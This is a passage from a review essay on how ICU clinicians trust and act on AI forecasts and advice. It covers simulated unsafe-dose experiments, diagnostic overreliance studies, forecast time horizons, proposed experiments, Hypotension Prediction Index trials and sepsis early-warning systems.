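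Two details of the memory experiment also seem relevant to intensive care. Wrong advice lowered trust more when it led someone to change a right answer (−5.0) than when they ignored it (−3.7). By analogy, a false alarm that sends a nurse on a short walk may harm trust less than one that leads to unnecessary antibiotics. Right advice raised trust more when the person had first been wrong (+1.9) than when they had already been right (+1.2). The cardiothoracic staff seemed to want the first kind of advice when they asked for forecasts of things they did not already know.

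### Recognising unsafe treatment advice in a simulated ICU

A tool that has been accurate in the past can still be wrong about the current case. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested whether 38 intensive care physicians in London could recognise bad treatment advice. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis in the simulated ICU described earlier, where an experimenter played the nurse.

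For each patient, the physician chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior opinion. They then saw the AI's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation, and could revise their own. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. This question distinguished doses that physicians considered dangerous from those they only disagreed with.

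The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each physician received four safe and two unsafe recommendations, always starting with a safe one to establish some trust. The unsafe ones advised extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in a blood-pressure drug for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. The physicians read that the system had done well on past records but had not been tested on current patients.

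The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure in the paper's summary, that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, also counts cases where the physician asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Physicians neither stopped nor referred about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations. By the signal detection measure described earlier, they were fairly good at telling safe advice from unsafe (*d′* of about 1.5) and leaned slightly towards rejecting advice in general.

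Unsafe advice also made physicians more likely to want a senior or second opinion. They wanted one in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Junior physicians asked for one 70% of the time, compared with 28% for senior physicians. A junior doctor with nobody to ask at night might therefore be less safe than these results suggest.

The physicians distinguished less between safe and unsafe advice in their own prescriptions, where the weight they gave the AI's recommendations did not differ significantly between the two. The average change in noradrenaline was larger after unsafe advice (0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01), partly because the unsafe doses were so far from normal. A physician could refuse to let the AI give a dangerous dose and still move their own prescription towards it. However, the physicians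 whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to be the ones who asked for help.

After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to persuade the physician not to stop the dose. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and accepted the unsafe dose. That is too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but it is a reason to study teams, since the nurse on a real unit is often the first to see a forecast and may add her own opinion when passing it on.

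*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* analyses in more detail the usable eye-tracking data from nineteen of the physicians. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looks were at the recommendation. There was no clear increase in looks at the explanations, though the experiment was too small to rule out a difference. The physicians did not look more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice.

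Most physicians seem to have recognised a dangerous dose by comparing it with the one they had just chosen, and to have felt no need to investigate further. This worked because the unsafe doses were so extreme. They were also far from what the physicians expected, so the experiment can't show whether the physicians were responding to the danger or simply to the disagreement. The physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations, which might suggest that they were responding partly to disagreement. But "safe" meant only that a dose was not extreme, and a physician could have had a good reason to refuse it.

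### Wrong diagnoses and other errors outside intensive care

In experiments on diagnosis, doctors have been much worse at resisting wrong advice. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine to diagnose eight patients from chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the doctors that it came from an AI.

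Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases where the advice was wrong, and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had written it, but this did not affect how accurate their diagnoses were.

In *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem among 220 physicians interpreting medical images. When the AI explained its reading of the particular image, physicians were right 92.8% of the time if its advice was correct and 23.6% if it was incorrect, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*.

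These figures can exaggerate the harm. Gaube and colleagues had no group that worked without advice, so some of their physicians may have made the same mistakes anyway, especially on the difficult X-rays. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared consultations with and without advice. In the experiment, 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. An AI listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only 140. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

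The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's suggestion.

| AI's suggestion | Displayed to the doctor | Hidden from the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. Doctors who did not see the suggestion made the same error in 19 of 47, so about 21 of the 29 errors would probably have happened without any overreliance. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09), and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a slight reduction in matching errors to an increase of 37 percentage points.

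Displaying a suggestion raised agreement by about the same amount whether it was right (18 points) or wrong (17 points), but the doctors already agreed with most of the correct suggestions, so they had fewer chances to change their minds about those. Among cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, they seem to have adopted about half of the correct suggestions and just over a quarter of the wrong ones. These are rough estimates from small numbers, but they suggest that the doctors had some ability to recognise errors.

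Seeing the AI's suggestions probably helped the doctors on balance. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. The benefit came from the hardest cases, and in the easiest quarter of cases the doctors did slightly worse with the AI. An ICU tool might similarly help most when staff are unsure and do some harm when they would have been right without it.

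In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked three AI models' answers to 315 cases, mostly from examinations and textbooks. The cases covered diagnoses, treatments and choices of laboratory test. One of the models, OpenAI's o3 (2025), could search medical guidelines and use other tools while the physicians saw what it was doing. The physicians ranked o3's answer first in 105 of the 110 cases it got right (95.5%) and in 49 of the 205 it got wrong (23.9%).

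This suggests that they were good at recognising its correct answers. But a third of the answers they ranked first were wrong, and ranking an answer first does not show that a physician would rely on it. They had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, and they might not have used any of them on a patient. The rankings can also make physicians look too sceptical. When o3 had no access to tools, physicians ranked 37 of its 70 correct answers below first place, which the researchers count as distrust of a correct output. But they may have preferred another model's correct answer.

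### Why a wrong forecast may be harder to recognise

In all these experiments, a doctor could in principle have spotted the error when it appeared. A broken rib is visible on an X-ray whether or not the AI mentions it, and a doctor can recognise an extreme dose. A wrong forecast often shows no visible sign of error. If a tool estimates a 60% risk of septic shock for a patient whose real risk is 20%, the number looks as plausible as any other. Staff can catch some errors, such as a score that rose because a sensor fell off, but they will probably recognise a smaller share of wrong forecasts than the London physicians did of unsafe doses.

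Clinicians who use forecasts may have to depend more on what they have read or seen of the tool's overall accuracy. The evidence on both comes mostly from people who were not treating anyone, and it may not apply to clinicians treating critically ill patients. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 2% of clinicians strongly distrusted AI recommendations for stable ward patients, compared with 12% for critically ill ICU patients. The experiment by Katzburg and colleagues did not test whether intensive care physicians rely more on more accurate predictions, because every prediction they saw was accurate.

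### Testing accuracy with forecasts

A simulation could separate the effects of stated and experienced accuracy. ICU nurses and doctors would each respond to 40 warnings about simulated patients and learn after each one whether the event happened. Half the participants would see warnings that were right 60% of the time, and the other half would see warnings that were right 30% of the time. Before starting, some participants in each half would read a high accuracy figure, some a low one and some none. The researchers could do this without lying by using the method of Yin and colleagues, who built several models whose accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% and 95%, but which all made the same predictions about the cases in the experiment.

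If stated accuracy matters, people who had read different accuracy figures would respond differently from the first warning onward. If experience matters, responses to the two tools would become more different as staff saw the results. After 20 warnings, people with the better tool would have seen about 12 correct ones and the others about six, a difference large enough that chance would rarely erase it.

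Whether accuracy appears to affect reliance can depend on which response researchers record. By the invented thresholds used earlier, a bedside check is worthwhile when more than 9% of warnings are right, and treatment that may come too late to help much is worthwhile when more than 50% are right. A sensible nurse would therefore check the patient after a warning from either tool, but her decision about treatment should depend on which tool gave the warning. A researcher who recorded only checks might wrongly conclude that accuracy made no difference to her. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) cautions against defining a clinical tool's success by whether clinicians trust and rely on it appropriately, so the researchers should also count how many patients received the right care.

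To recognise errors in single cases, staff need some clue that a forecast is wrong. The researchers could include some forecasts that are wrong because of a faulty reading that staff could discover at the bedside, and others that are wrong for no visible reason. If staff rejected only the first kind, they would be checking the data well, and more vigilance would not help them with the second. A comparison group would have to assess the same patients without forecasts, because Cusacovich and colleagues found many errors matching the AI's among doctors who had not seen its suggestions.

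A hospital replacing its forecasting model with a better one could then test whether the results hold in real work. It would introduce the new model in randomly chosen units first and set both models to give the same number of warnings per shift, so that a lighter workload could not explain any change. Before the switch, it would run both models without showing staff the predictions to measure how often each was right, because treatment distorts that figure once staff begin to respond. If staff did not know which model their unit had, any growing difference between the two groups of units in how often staff prepared a drug or called a doctor would have to come from experience with the models.

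## Whether a longer time horizon lowers trust

No published experiment seems to have varied both the accuracy and the time horizon of forecasts shown to intensive care staff, so it is unknown whether clinicians trust a 24-hour forecast less than an equally accurate one-hour forecast. They might do so for at least four reasons: longer-range forecasts are usually less accurate, there may be nothing at the bedside to check the forecast against, staff may not be able to do anything useful yet, and they may never learn whether the forecast was right.

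The most direct evidence comes from ICU physicians who judged warnings given at different times before treatment, but they were not shown a stated time horizon. In a somewhat less direct study, three ICU clinicians predicted deaths 30 and 90 days ahead and then reviewed a computer's predictions for the same patients. One experiment varied accuracy and horizon separately, but its participants were outpatients choosing between hypothetical tools.

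### Warnings judged hours before treatment

In the review of ICUGuardian's 46 warnings, three physicians rated how appropriate a warning would be at two points, when the software gave it and when staff started treatment. The scale ran from 1 (insufficient clinical support) to 5 (clear support), with 3 as acceptable. Yang and colleagues then grouped the average ratings by lead time.

| Lead time | Warnings | Rating when the software warned | Rating when treatment started |
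|---|---|---|---|
| Warning came after treatment | 2 | 3.50 | 4.17 |
| Up to 3 hours | 12 | 4.03 | 3.78 |
| 3–6 hours | 11 | 3.76 | 3.42 |
| 6–9 hours | 11 | 3.82 | 3.58 |
| 9–12 hours | 5 | 3.53 | 3.47 |
| More than 12 hours | 5 | 2.73 | 2.53 |

The ratings of the software's warning times stay above 3 for warnings up to 12 hours ahead and drop below 3 for longer ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that physicians generally found warnings appropriate up to 12 hours ahead, and most consistently within six hours.

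However, the ratings in the last column drop too. In the five cases with the longest lead times, the physicians gave an even lower rating to a warning at the moment when staff began treatment. These patients' records probably never showed a strong reason for treatment, so the low rating may have little to do with how early the warning came. The five warnings also came from only four patients. If the physicians had rated just one of the five two points higher, the average would have been 3.13, which is acceptable.

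Comparing the two ratings for the same patients is fairer. The software's time scored higher by 0.25, 0.33, 0.24, 0.07 and 0.20 points in the five groups where the warning came first. These differences don't fall steadily as the lead time grows, and each could be due to chance.

The way the researchers paired warnings with treatments may also have lowered the ratings at long lead times. When no warning matched a treatment, they used the nearest earlier warning about the same kind of treatment. A warning 14 hours before a treatment could therefore have been about a separate problem that had since passed.

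The physicians rated how well the patient's record supported a warning, which is closer to measuring whether there was anything to verify than whether they trusted the software. For most warnings, the record probably did contain something to verify. Yang and colleagues compared patients' measurements at the times of ICUGuardian's treatment warnings with those at matched times without warnings. Of the 27 measurements they could compare, 13 differed significantly. For example, blood pressure was lower when the software warned that a patient would need a drug to raise it. Like TREWS, which gives a warning only after a sign of organ dysfunction, ICUGuardian tended to warn about patients who already had something wrong with them.

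The good ratings at six to nine hours therefore don't show how physicians would respond to a forecast about a patient who looks well. But the physicians had no strong preference for later warnings. In 138 comparisons, they preferred the software's time in 41, preferred the start of treatment in 27, accepted both in 41 and rejected both in 29.

### Predictions of death at 30 and 90 days

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, tested Decision2Care, a program that estimates a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing an answer. It selects which parts of a patient's record to read, then estimates the chance of death within 7, 30 and 90 days. The predictions used only what was on record eight hours after the patient arrived at the emergency department.

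Three ICU clinicians from Aachen, who also co-wrote the paper, predicted survival for 72 patients from a Boston hospital. The patients had conditions such as sepsis, kidney injury or bleeding in the brain. For each patient, the clinicians chose the most likely outcome (death within 7 days, death on days 8 to 30, death on days 31 to 90, or survival past 90 days). They also estimated the chance of death by 30 and by 90 days and rated how sure they were. They saw the program's input and predictions only after making their own.

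| | Unsure at 30 days | Unsure at 90 days | AUROC at 30 days | AUROC at 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 71% | 76% | 0.720 | 0.655 |
| Clinician 2 | 51% | 51% | 0.755 | 0.741 |
| Clinician 3 | 21% | 21% | 0.670 | 0.637 |
| Decision2Care | – | – | 0.707 | 0.628 |

All three clinicians were less accurate at 90 days than at 30, but as a group they were only slightly less sure. They were unsure about 103 of their 216 predictions at 30 days and 107 at 90 days, and one clinician accounted for the whole difference. Certainty varied far more between clinicians than between horizons, and the clinician who was least often unsure was also the least accurate.

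If clinicians don't notice that their own predictions get worse at longer horizons, they may also trust a tool's longer forecasts too much, although confidence in one's own prediction is different from trust in a tool. The difference between 30 and 90 days may also feel small because both are far off, while the difference between 15 minutes and 12 hours could feel much larger to a nurse whose shift ends in between.

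The accuracy figures are low because the researchers deliberately chose many patients for whom the program's 90-day prediction was wrong. It was wrong for 33 of the 72 patients (46%), compared with 26% of all the patients the researchers could have chosen. This selection also exaggerates how much worse the program does at 90 days than at 30. Across all of the roughly 8,500 cases, its AUROC fell only from 0.871 to 0.849.

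After seeing the program's prediction, the clinicians agreed with its choice of period in 143 of 216 reviews (66%) and considered the prediction at least defensible in 182 (84%). Each clinician gave one answer about the whole prediction, so the study can't show whether they accepted a 7-day forecast more readily than a 90-day one. It also can't show how much weight they gave the program's advice, because they didn't revise their own estimates.

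Agreement ranged from 56% for the most accurate clinician to 74% for the least accurate. Better forecasters may have noticed more of the program's errors, but with only three clinicians, the pattern may be a coincidence.

A long forecast seems hard to verify. In 20 of the 33 cases where the program was wrong about survival to 90 days, at least two of the three clinicians had independently made the same mistake, and in ten cases all three had. They had no time limit and could see everything available to the program, typically 124 records per patient. A busy doctor checking such a forecast against the chart would probably miss many of the same errors, although a doctor at the bedside could also examine the patient.

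### How patients traded time against accuracy

*Preferences for predictive model characteristics among people living with chronic lung disease* (Yadav, Courtright and colleagues, 2020, *Medical Decision Making*) reports a discrete choice experiment based on interviews with 200 patients at three lung clinics in Philadelphia. The researchers taught the patients what sensitivity, specificity, uncertainty ranges and time horizons are, then showed each of them 12 pairs of hypothetical models for predicting death in hospital and asked them to choose one model from each pair. In an extra pair where one model was better in every way, 189 of the 200 chose it, so most seem to have understood the task.

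When other features were equal, the patients preferred a longer horizon. They would give up about 6.1 months of it (plausible range 3.7 to 8.5) for one more percentage point of specificity. A model that predicted 12 months ahead with 80% specificity would therefore appeal to them about as much as one that predicted six months ahead with 81%. They valued sensitivity and specificity about equally.

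Many patients also cared about how precise the figures were. Almost a third always chose the model that was better on one particular feature, most often precision. The uncertainty ranges were either plus or minus 3 or plus or minus 20 percentage points, and this large difference may have made precision seem especially important.

The long horizon itself clearly did not deter these patients. They may have valued the extra time to plan their lives, whereas an ICU nurse has to decide what to do during a shift. The rate at which the patients traded time for accuracy can't apply to intensive care. At 6.1 months per percentage point of specificity, the difference between a one-hour and a 12-hour forecast would be worth less than a hundredth of a point, and no nurse would accept that rate.

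Yadav and colleagues also point out that a forecast's horizon can be too short or too long to be useful. It is easy to predict whether a patient sitting in a clinic will die within the next hour or within 100 years, but neither prediction helps anyone. The useful forecasts lie in between, where prediction is harder. Trust might similarly rise as a horizon lengthens from seconds to hours, because staff gain time to respond, and fall as it lengthens from hours to weeks.

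### Four explanations for a difference between horizons

Suppose an ICU found that its staff acted on 60% of one-hour warnings but only 30% of 24-hour warnings. The staff may distrust long forecasts, but the gap could have other causes, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

If staff respond less to longer forecasts because these are less accurate, their trust is well calibrated. But they would be wrong to discount every long forecast, because accuracy does not always fall as the horizon lengthens. In one group of 541 patients with kidney injury, Decision2Care's AUROC was 0.807 for death within 30 days and 0.806 for death within 90. In a group with blood clots in the lungs, it was higher at 90 days (0.869) than at 30 (0.777), although only 21 of those patients had died by day 30.

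If staff instead hold back because they can't check the forecast, they should be more willing to act on a 24-hour warning that comes with a worrying blood test than on a one-hour warning about a patient who looks healthy. The horizon would matter only because longer-range warnings tend to come before there are signs of illness to check them against.

A doctor may also believe a 24-hour warning but not act on it, because the only available treatment would be harmful if given a day early. The horizon would then affect the doctor's actions but not how likely the doctor thinks the event is.

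Late feedback changes trust more slowly. If a nurse learned whether one-hour warnings were correct but not whether 24-hour warnings were, her trust in the two would start out equal and then diverge.

A longer time horizon doesn't necessarily lower trust. If wrong advice lowers trust more than right advice raises it, as in the memory experiment, a tool whose warnings are mostly wrong could lose trust faster at shorter horizons, where staff see the results. Late feedback might then help preserve trust in a long forecast.

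### Forecasts that change while staff wait

While staff wait for an outcome, they may see the forecast change several times, as Saturday's weather forecast changes during the week. They could take each change as a sign that the earlier forecast was wrong, even when it was as good as the information available at the time allowed.

In an invented example, a tool estimates at noon that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of septic shock by midnight. At 6 p.m., it updates the estimates using new blood tests.

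| Estimate at six o'clock | Patients | Go into shock by midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to 60% | 40 | 24 |
| Falls to 10% | 60 | 6 |

Thirty of the 100 patients went into shock, as the noon forecast implied. But the estimate changed for every patient, and for 60 of them the change looked like a retraction of the warning. A nurse who had prepared a drug for one of those 60 might reasonably feel that the tool had wasted her time.

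A good forecast has to move, because it starts somewhere between 0 and 1 and the patient ends up at one or the other. If a tool uses its information properly, nobody can predict from its past estimates whether the next change will be up or down. The squares of the changes, including the final step to the outcome, then add up on average to a fixed amount:

average total of squared changes = *p* × (1 − *p*)

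where *p* is the first estimate. For 30%, this is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. In the example, the update at six o'clock contributes 0.06 and the outcome contributes the other 0.15. A hospital could run this check on its own records. If a tool's estimates move much more than the formula allows, they are probably reacting to noise, and staff would be right to trust them less.

The check works only for forecasts of the same event by the same deadline. Many ICU tools instead predict what will happen within the next 12 hours, so a noon forecast runs to midnight and a 6 p.m. forecast runs to 6 a.m. The estimate can change just because it covers a different period.

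A single piece of information can change a forecast greatly. Decision2Care estimated the risk of death in hospital for two ICU patients with bleeding in the brain. After a scan report, its estimate rose from 25% to 79% for a man who later died and fell from 38% to 13% for a woman who went home. The program was run on existing records, but a live forecast could change just as sharply when a scan result arrives.

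It is unclear how ICU staff would react to such jumps. The clinicians at the children's hospital said they would reassess a patient whose predicted risk was rising, however uncertain the score, so a rising estimate may draw more attention than a steady one. A falling estimate seems more likely to lower trust. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same final estimate of 40%. One group would have seen it stay at 40% all afternoon, and the other would have seen it fall from 70%. If the second group trusted the final estimate less, the fall would be the cause.

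### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

An experiment with simulated patients could test all four explanations at once. ICU nurses and doctors would each judge 48 patients, half with a warning about the next hour and half with one about the next 24 hours. Half the patients at each horizon would have a sign that staff could check, such as rising blood lactate. For half the patients, the options would include a small step worth taking now, such as repeating a test. For the rest, staff could only treat immediately or wait.

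As in the experiment proposed earlier for comparing horizons, participants would revise a risk estimate after each warning, rate their trust in the warning and choose an action. The researchers would select patients whose risk was about the same with and without a sign, because otherwise the sign itself would make the warning more believable.

Some participants would use a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at both horizons. The others would use a tool that was just as accurate at one hour but had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% at 24 hours. The researchers would tell everyone these figures, which determine how much a warning should raise a participant's estimate of the risk. If the risk starts at 10%, the more accurate warning multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the risk to 47%, while the less accurate one multiplies them by 3 and raises it to 25%. A participant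 with the second tool who estimated the risk at 47% after a one-hour warning and 25% after a 24-hour one would be treating both correctly. A participant with the first tool who made the same estimates would be giving the 24-hour warning too little weight because of its longer horizon.

Half the participants using each tool would learn every outcome immediately. The other half would learn the one-hour outcomes immediately but the 24-hour outcomes only after the experiment, which is closer to ordinary work.

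| Explanation | What should happen to the gap between one-hour and 24-hour warnings |
|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | It disappears when both are equally accurate |
| Nothing to verify | It shrinks when the patient has a sign that staff can check |
| No action to take | It appears in actions but not in revised estimates, and shrinks when there is a cheap early step |
| Late feedback | It is absent at first and develops only among participants who don't learn the 24-hour outcomes |

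More than one explanation could be true, and the design would show roughly how much each contributes. Detecting that a visible sign narrows the gap by ten percentage points takes about four times as many decisions as detecting a ten-point gap, because the researchers have to compare two gaps instead of one. If detecting a ten-point gap takes 390 decisions for each of the two horizons, as estimated earlier, this design would need about 3,100 decisions, or 65 clinicians judging 48 patients each.

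The clinicians in Bao and colleagues' study typically took 3.4 minutes to make their own prediction and another 1.2 minutes to review the program's. At that pace, 48 patients would take each clinician nearly four hours, so the researchers would probably have to use shorter patient records or split the work into two sessions.

A hospital could use the result to decide what to change. If staff ignored 24-hour warnings because they had nothing to check, the software could show the test results behind each warning. If they lacked a useful response, the hospital could agree on one, such as a repeat blood test. If they never learned the outcomes, the hospital could send each nurse and doctor a note about what happened to the patients they were warned about.

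## What staff do with forecasts in working hospitals

Hospitals have used forecasts covering minutes to 30 days ahead, both in trials and in ordinary care, and some have recorded what staff did with them. Most of this evidence comes from operating theatres, emergency departments and general wards. The 2026 study of a blood pressure forecast in intensive care hid the forecast from staff, so it measured the tool's accuracy but not how staff would have responded.

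### Minutes: trials of a blood pressure alarm

The Hypotension Prediction Index is a score from 1 to 100 that software calculates from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. The usual alarm threshold is 85. *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* gives the developers' accuracy figures, which are 88% sensitivity and 87% specificity 15 minutes before low blood pressure, and 92% for both at five minutes.

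Two trials published in 2020 tested whether anaesthetists who saw the Hypotension Prediction Index could prevent low blood pressure during surgery, with conflicting results. In the Amsterdam trial, HYPE, the median patient spent 8.0 minutes with low pressure when staff used the index and 32.7 minutes when they did not, according to a trade-press summary (Mathias, 2020). *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension during Moderate- to High-risk Noncardiac Surgery* (Maheshwari, Shimada and colleagues, 2020) found no difference.

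Both trials used a measure that combines how low the pressure fell with how long it stayed there:

average shortfall = (mmHg below 65 × minutes below 65) ÷ minutes of surgery

A patient whose pressure stays at 50 mmHg for five minutes of a two-hour operation scores 15 × 5 ÷ 120, or about 0.6 mmHg. The table gives the median scores in these trials and in a later one, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*.

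| Trial | Patients | With the index | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYPE | 68 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* | 99 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Staff probably followed the alarm more closely in the Amsterdam trial than in the trial by Maheshwari and colleagues. Wijnberge, Schenk and colleagues (2019) set out the Amsterdam protocol in advance in *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*. The anaesthetist was to act on each alarm, preferably within two minutes, using a chart to work out the cause and choose a treatment. The researchers briefed the team the day before, and one stayed in the theatre throughout the operation. In the other trial, staff gave no treatment after about half of the alarms. Maheshwari and colleagues suggested that the warning came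 too late, the treatment chart was too complicated, or clinicians ignored the alarm.

The table suggests another explanation. Patients who received usual care in the trial by Maheshwari and colleagues already had about as little low blood pressure as the Amsterdam patients whose doctors used the index. Even if doctors had always followed the alarm, the result might not have improved much.

Following the alarm can also have drawbacks. In the 99-patient trial, patients in the index group had high blood pressure more often and received more phenylephrine, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. HYPE found no increase in high blood pressure.

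Reducing low blood pressure would matter most if it protected patients' organs. Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025) tested whether it did in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, a study of 917 patients at 28 hospitals, 27 of them in Spain. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of patients whose care was guided by the index and 7.0% of those who received standard care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall complication rates were also similar, at 31.9% and 29.7%.

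The hospitals all had experience with the index, but no researcher observed the operations, and the trial did not record how often staff followed the protocol or what happened to blood pressure during surgery. Staff may have ignored many alarms, they may have prevented a good deal of low blood pressure without helping the kidneys, or the index may have added little to what skilled anaesthetists already did. Each explanation would call for a different remedy. The manufacturer's randomised trial might have helped, but ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial* lists it as terminated, with 407 patients enrolled.

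### Whether the index adds anything to the current pressure

Critics suspect, as Koebe and colleagues reported, that the index mostly reflects the current blood pressure. Part of their case is that the developers counted a pressure below 65 as an event and a pressure above 75 as no event, and left out the range between. In practice, many patients stay at 70 for hours, but a patient at 70 could appear in the developers' data only on the way to an event. A simple rule that warned at any pressure below 75 would therefore have seemed to cause no false alarms.

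In *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, Monard, Ferlay and colleagues (2026) tested the index on 40 patients in a Lausanne ICU. A machine was doing the work of the patients' kidneys and removing excess fluid, which can lower blood pressure. The researchers recorded the blood pressure waveform for 1,243 hours and calculated the index afterwards. They counted an event if blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for a minute, staff started or substantially increased noradrenaline, or the patient showed other signs of not tolerating the treatment.

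The index did well by the usual measures, with an AUROC of 0.89, a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 81.6% for events within 15 minutes. But only 54.7% of alarms preceded an event, and the average lead time was 103 seconds. At the time of correct alarms, the pressure already averaged 63.4 mmHg, although the index is supposed to predict a fall below 65 before it happens. A surgical study that Monard and colleagues cite had similar results, with a positive predictive value of 55.6% and a lead time of 2.6 minutes.

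These figures include a new alarm every 20 seconds while the index stays high, so one long episode can add dozens of correct predictions. Monard and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only alarms and events that followed a quiet period.

| What counted | Alarms | Followed by an event within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every 20-second reading | 65,801 | 54.7% |
| Alarms after at least 3 quiet minutes | 924 | 30.7% |
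| Alarms after at least 60 quiet minutes | 147 | 22.4% |

The middle row is probably closest to what a nurse would experience, with about nine alarms per patient in a 12-hour shift, six of them false. That is a nuisance, but a much smaller one than the median of 41 alarms an hour that Monard and colleagues warn could cause alarm fatigue. Their figure again counts every 20-second reading.

Only 19.4% of new events came within 15 minutes after a new alarm, but this figure may understate how often staff had warning. An alarm that began 20 minutes before the event and was still sounding would not count, although a nurse would surely have heard it. When Monard and colleagues counted every alarm, 99.4% of events had one in the 15 minutes before.

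Supporters can reply that randomised trials found less hypotension when staff used the index, and that those results do not depend on how researchers calculated its accuracy. The monitor also has a second screen that helps staff find the cause, such as too little fluid or a weak heartbeat, which a pressure reading alone does not show. However, in HYPE, one group had both an alarm and a treatment chart while the other had neither, so the chart or the extra attention may have produced the benefit.

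*Hypotension prediction index guided versus conventional goal directed therapy* made a fairer comparison during chest surgery, because the other group's treatment was also guided by circulation measurements. The index group had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure. An even better test would give both groups the same chart and the same number of alarms, but trigger one group's alarms with the index and the other's with a simple blood pressure threshold, such as 72 mmHg. If the results were equal, hospitals could get the same benefit from the monitors they already own.

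In intensive care, the short lead time may matter more than the false alarms. An anaesthetist is already beside the patient, with drugs drawn up, and can respond within the 103 seconds of warning. An ICU nurse who is with another patient may need most of that time to reach the bed. The nurse can then quickly slow the removal of fluid, but if the response requires a doctor's order, the alarm will usually come too late.

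### Hours: sepsis warnings at Johns Hopkins and Penn

Clinicians responded to an unusually high share of alerts from TREWS, the sepsis system that delays its alerts until there is a sign of organ dysfunction. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) followed the system for two years at five hospitals. TREWS identified 82% of 9,805 sepsis cases. Doctors or other prescribers evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those, or about a third of all alerts.

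Emergency department staff were more likely to respond than others, as were people who had dealt with an alert before. Familiarity may have built trust, but people inclined to respond also gain more experience of responding, so the link does not show which came first.

When a prescriber confirmed a sepsis alert from the TREWS early warning system within three hours, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than for other sepsis patients with an alert, after adjustment for how ill they were. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022) covered 6,877 sepsis patients whose alert came before any antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, again after adjustment, among patients whose alert a prescriber confirmed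 within three hours than among the rest.

The University of Pennsylvania's predictive sepsis alert had much less influence. In the survey by Ginestra and colleagues, 30% of nurses but only 9% of prescribers said it had changed the patient's care. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues, 2019) reports a positive predictive value of 29%. After the hospitals switched the alert on, staff ordered slightly more blood lactate tests and fluid, and patients who went to intensive care got there sooner, but the death rate did not change significantly.

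Staff could verify TREWS's alerts, but that may not be why it succeeded, because the two systems also differed in other ways, including what they asked of staff. TREWS required a prescriber to record a judgement, which makes a response more likely and easier to count. The studies also measured benefit differently. The Penn study compared patients before and after the alert went live, whereas the TREWS study compared patients whose doctors responded promptly with those whose doctors did not.

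*Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 studies of what health workers think about sepsis care. Their complaints about electronic warnings included frequent false alerts, low precision and opaque algorithms. Staff valued a prediction more when the patient's data were hard to interpret and when the alert came with a specific action. Nurses preferred actions from an established protocol, such as taking blood samples.

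### Hours to days: a forecast based on nurses' charting

CONCERN, the coloured circle that reflects how often nurses check on a patient and what they write, has much stronger evidence of benefit. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two American health systems either to show the score or to continue usual care for a year. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays.

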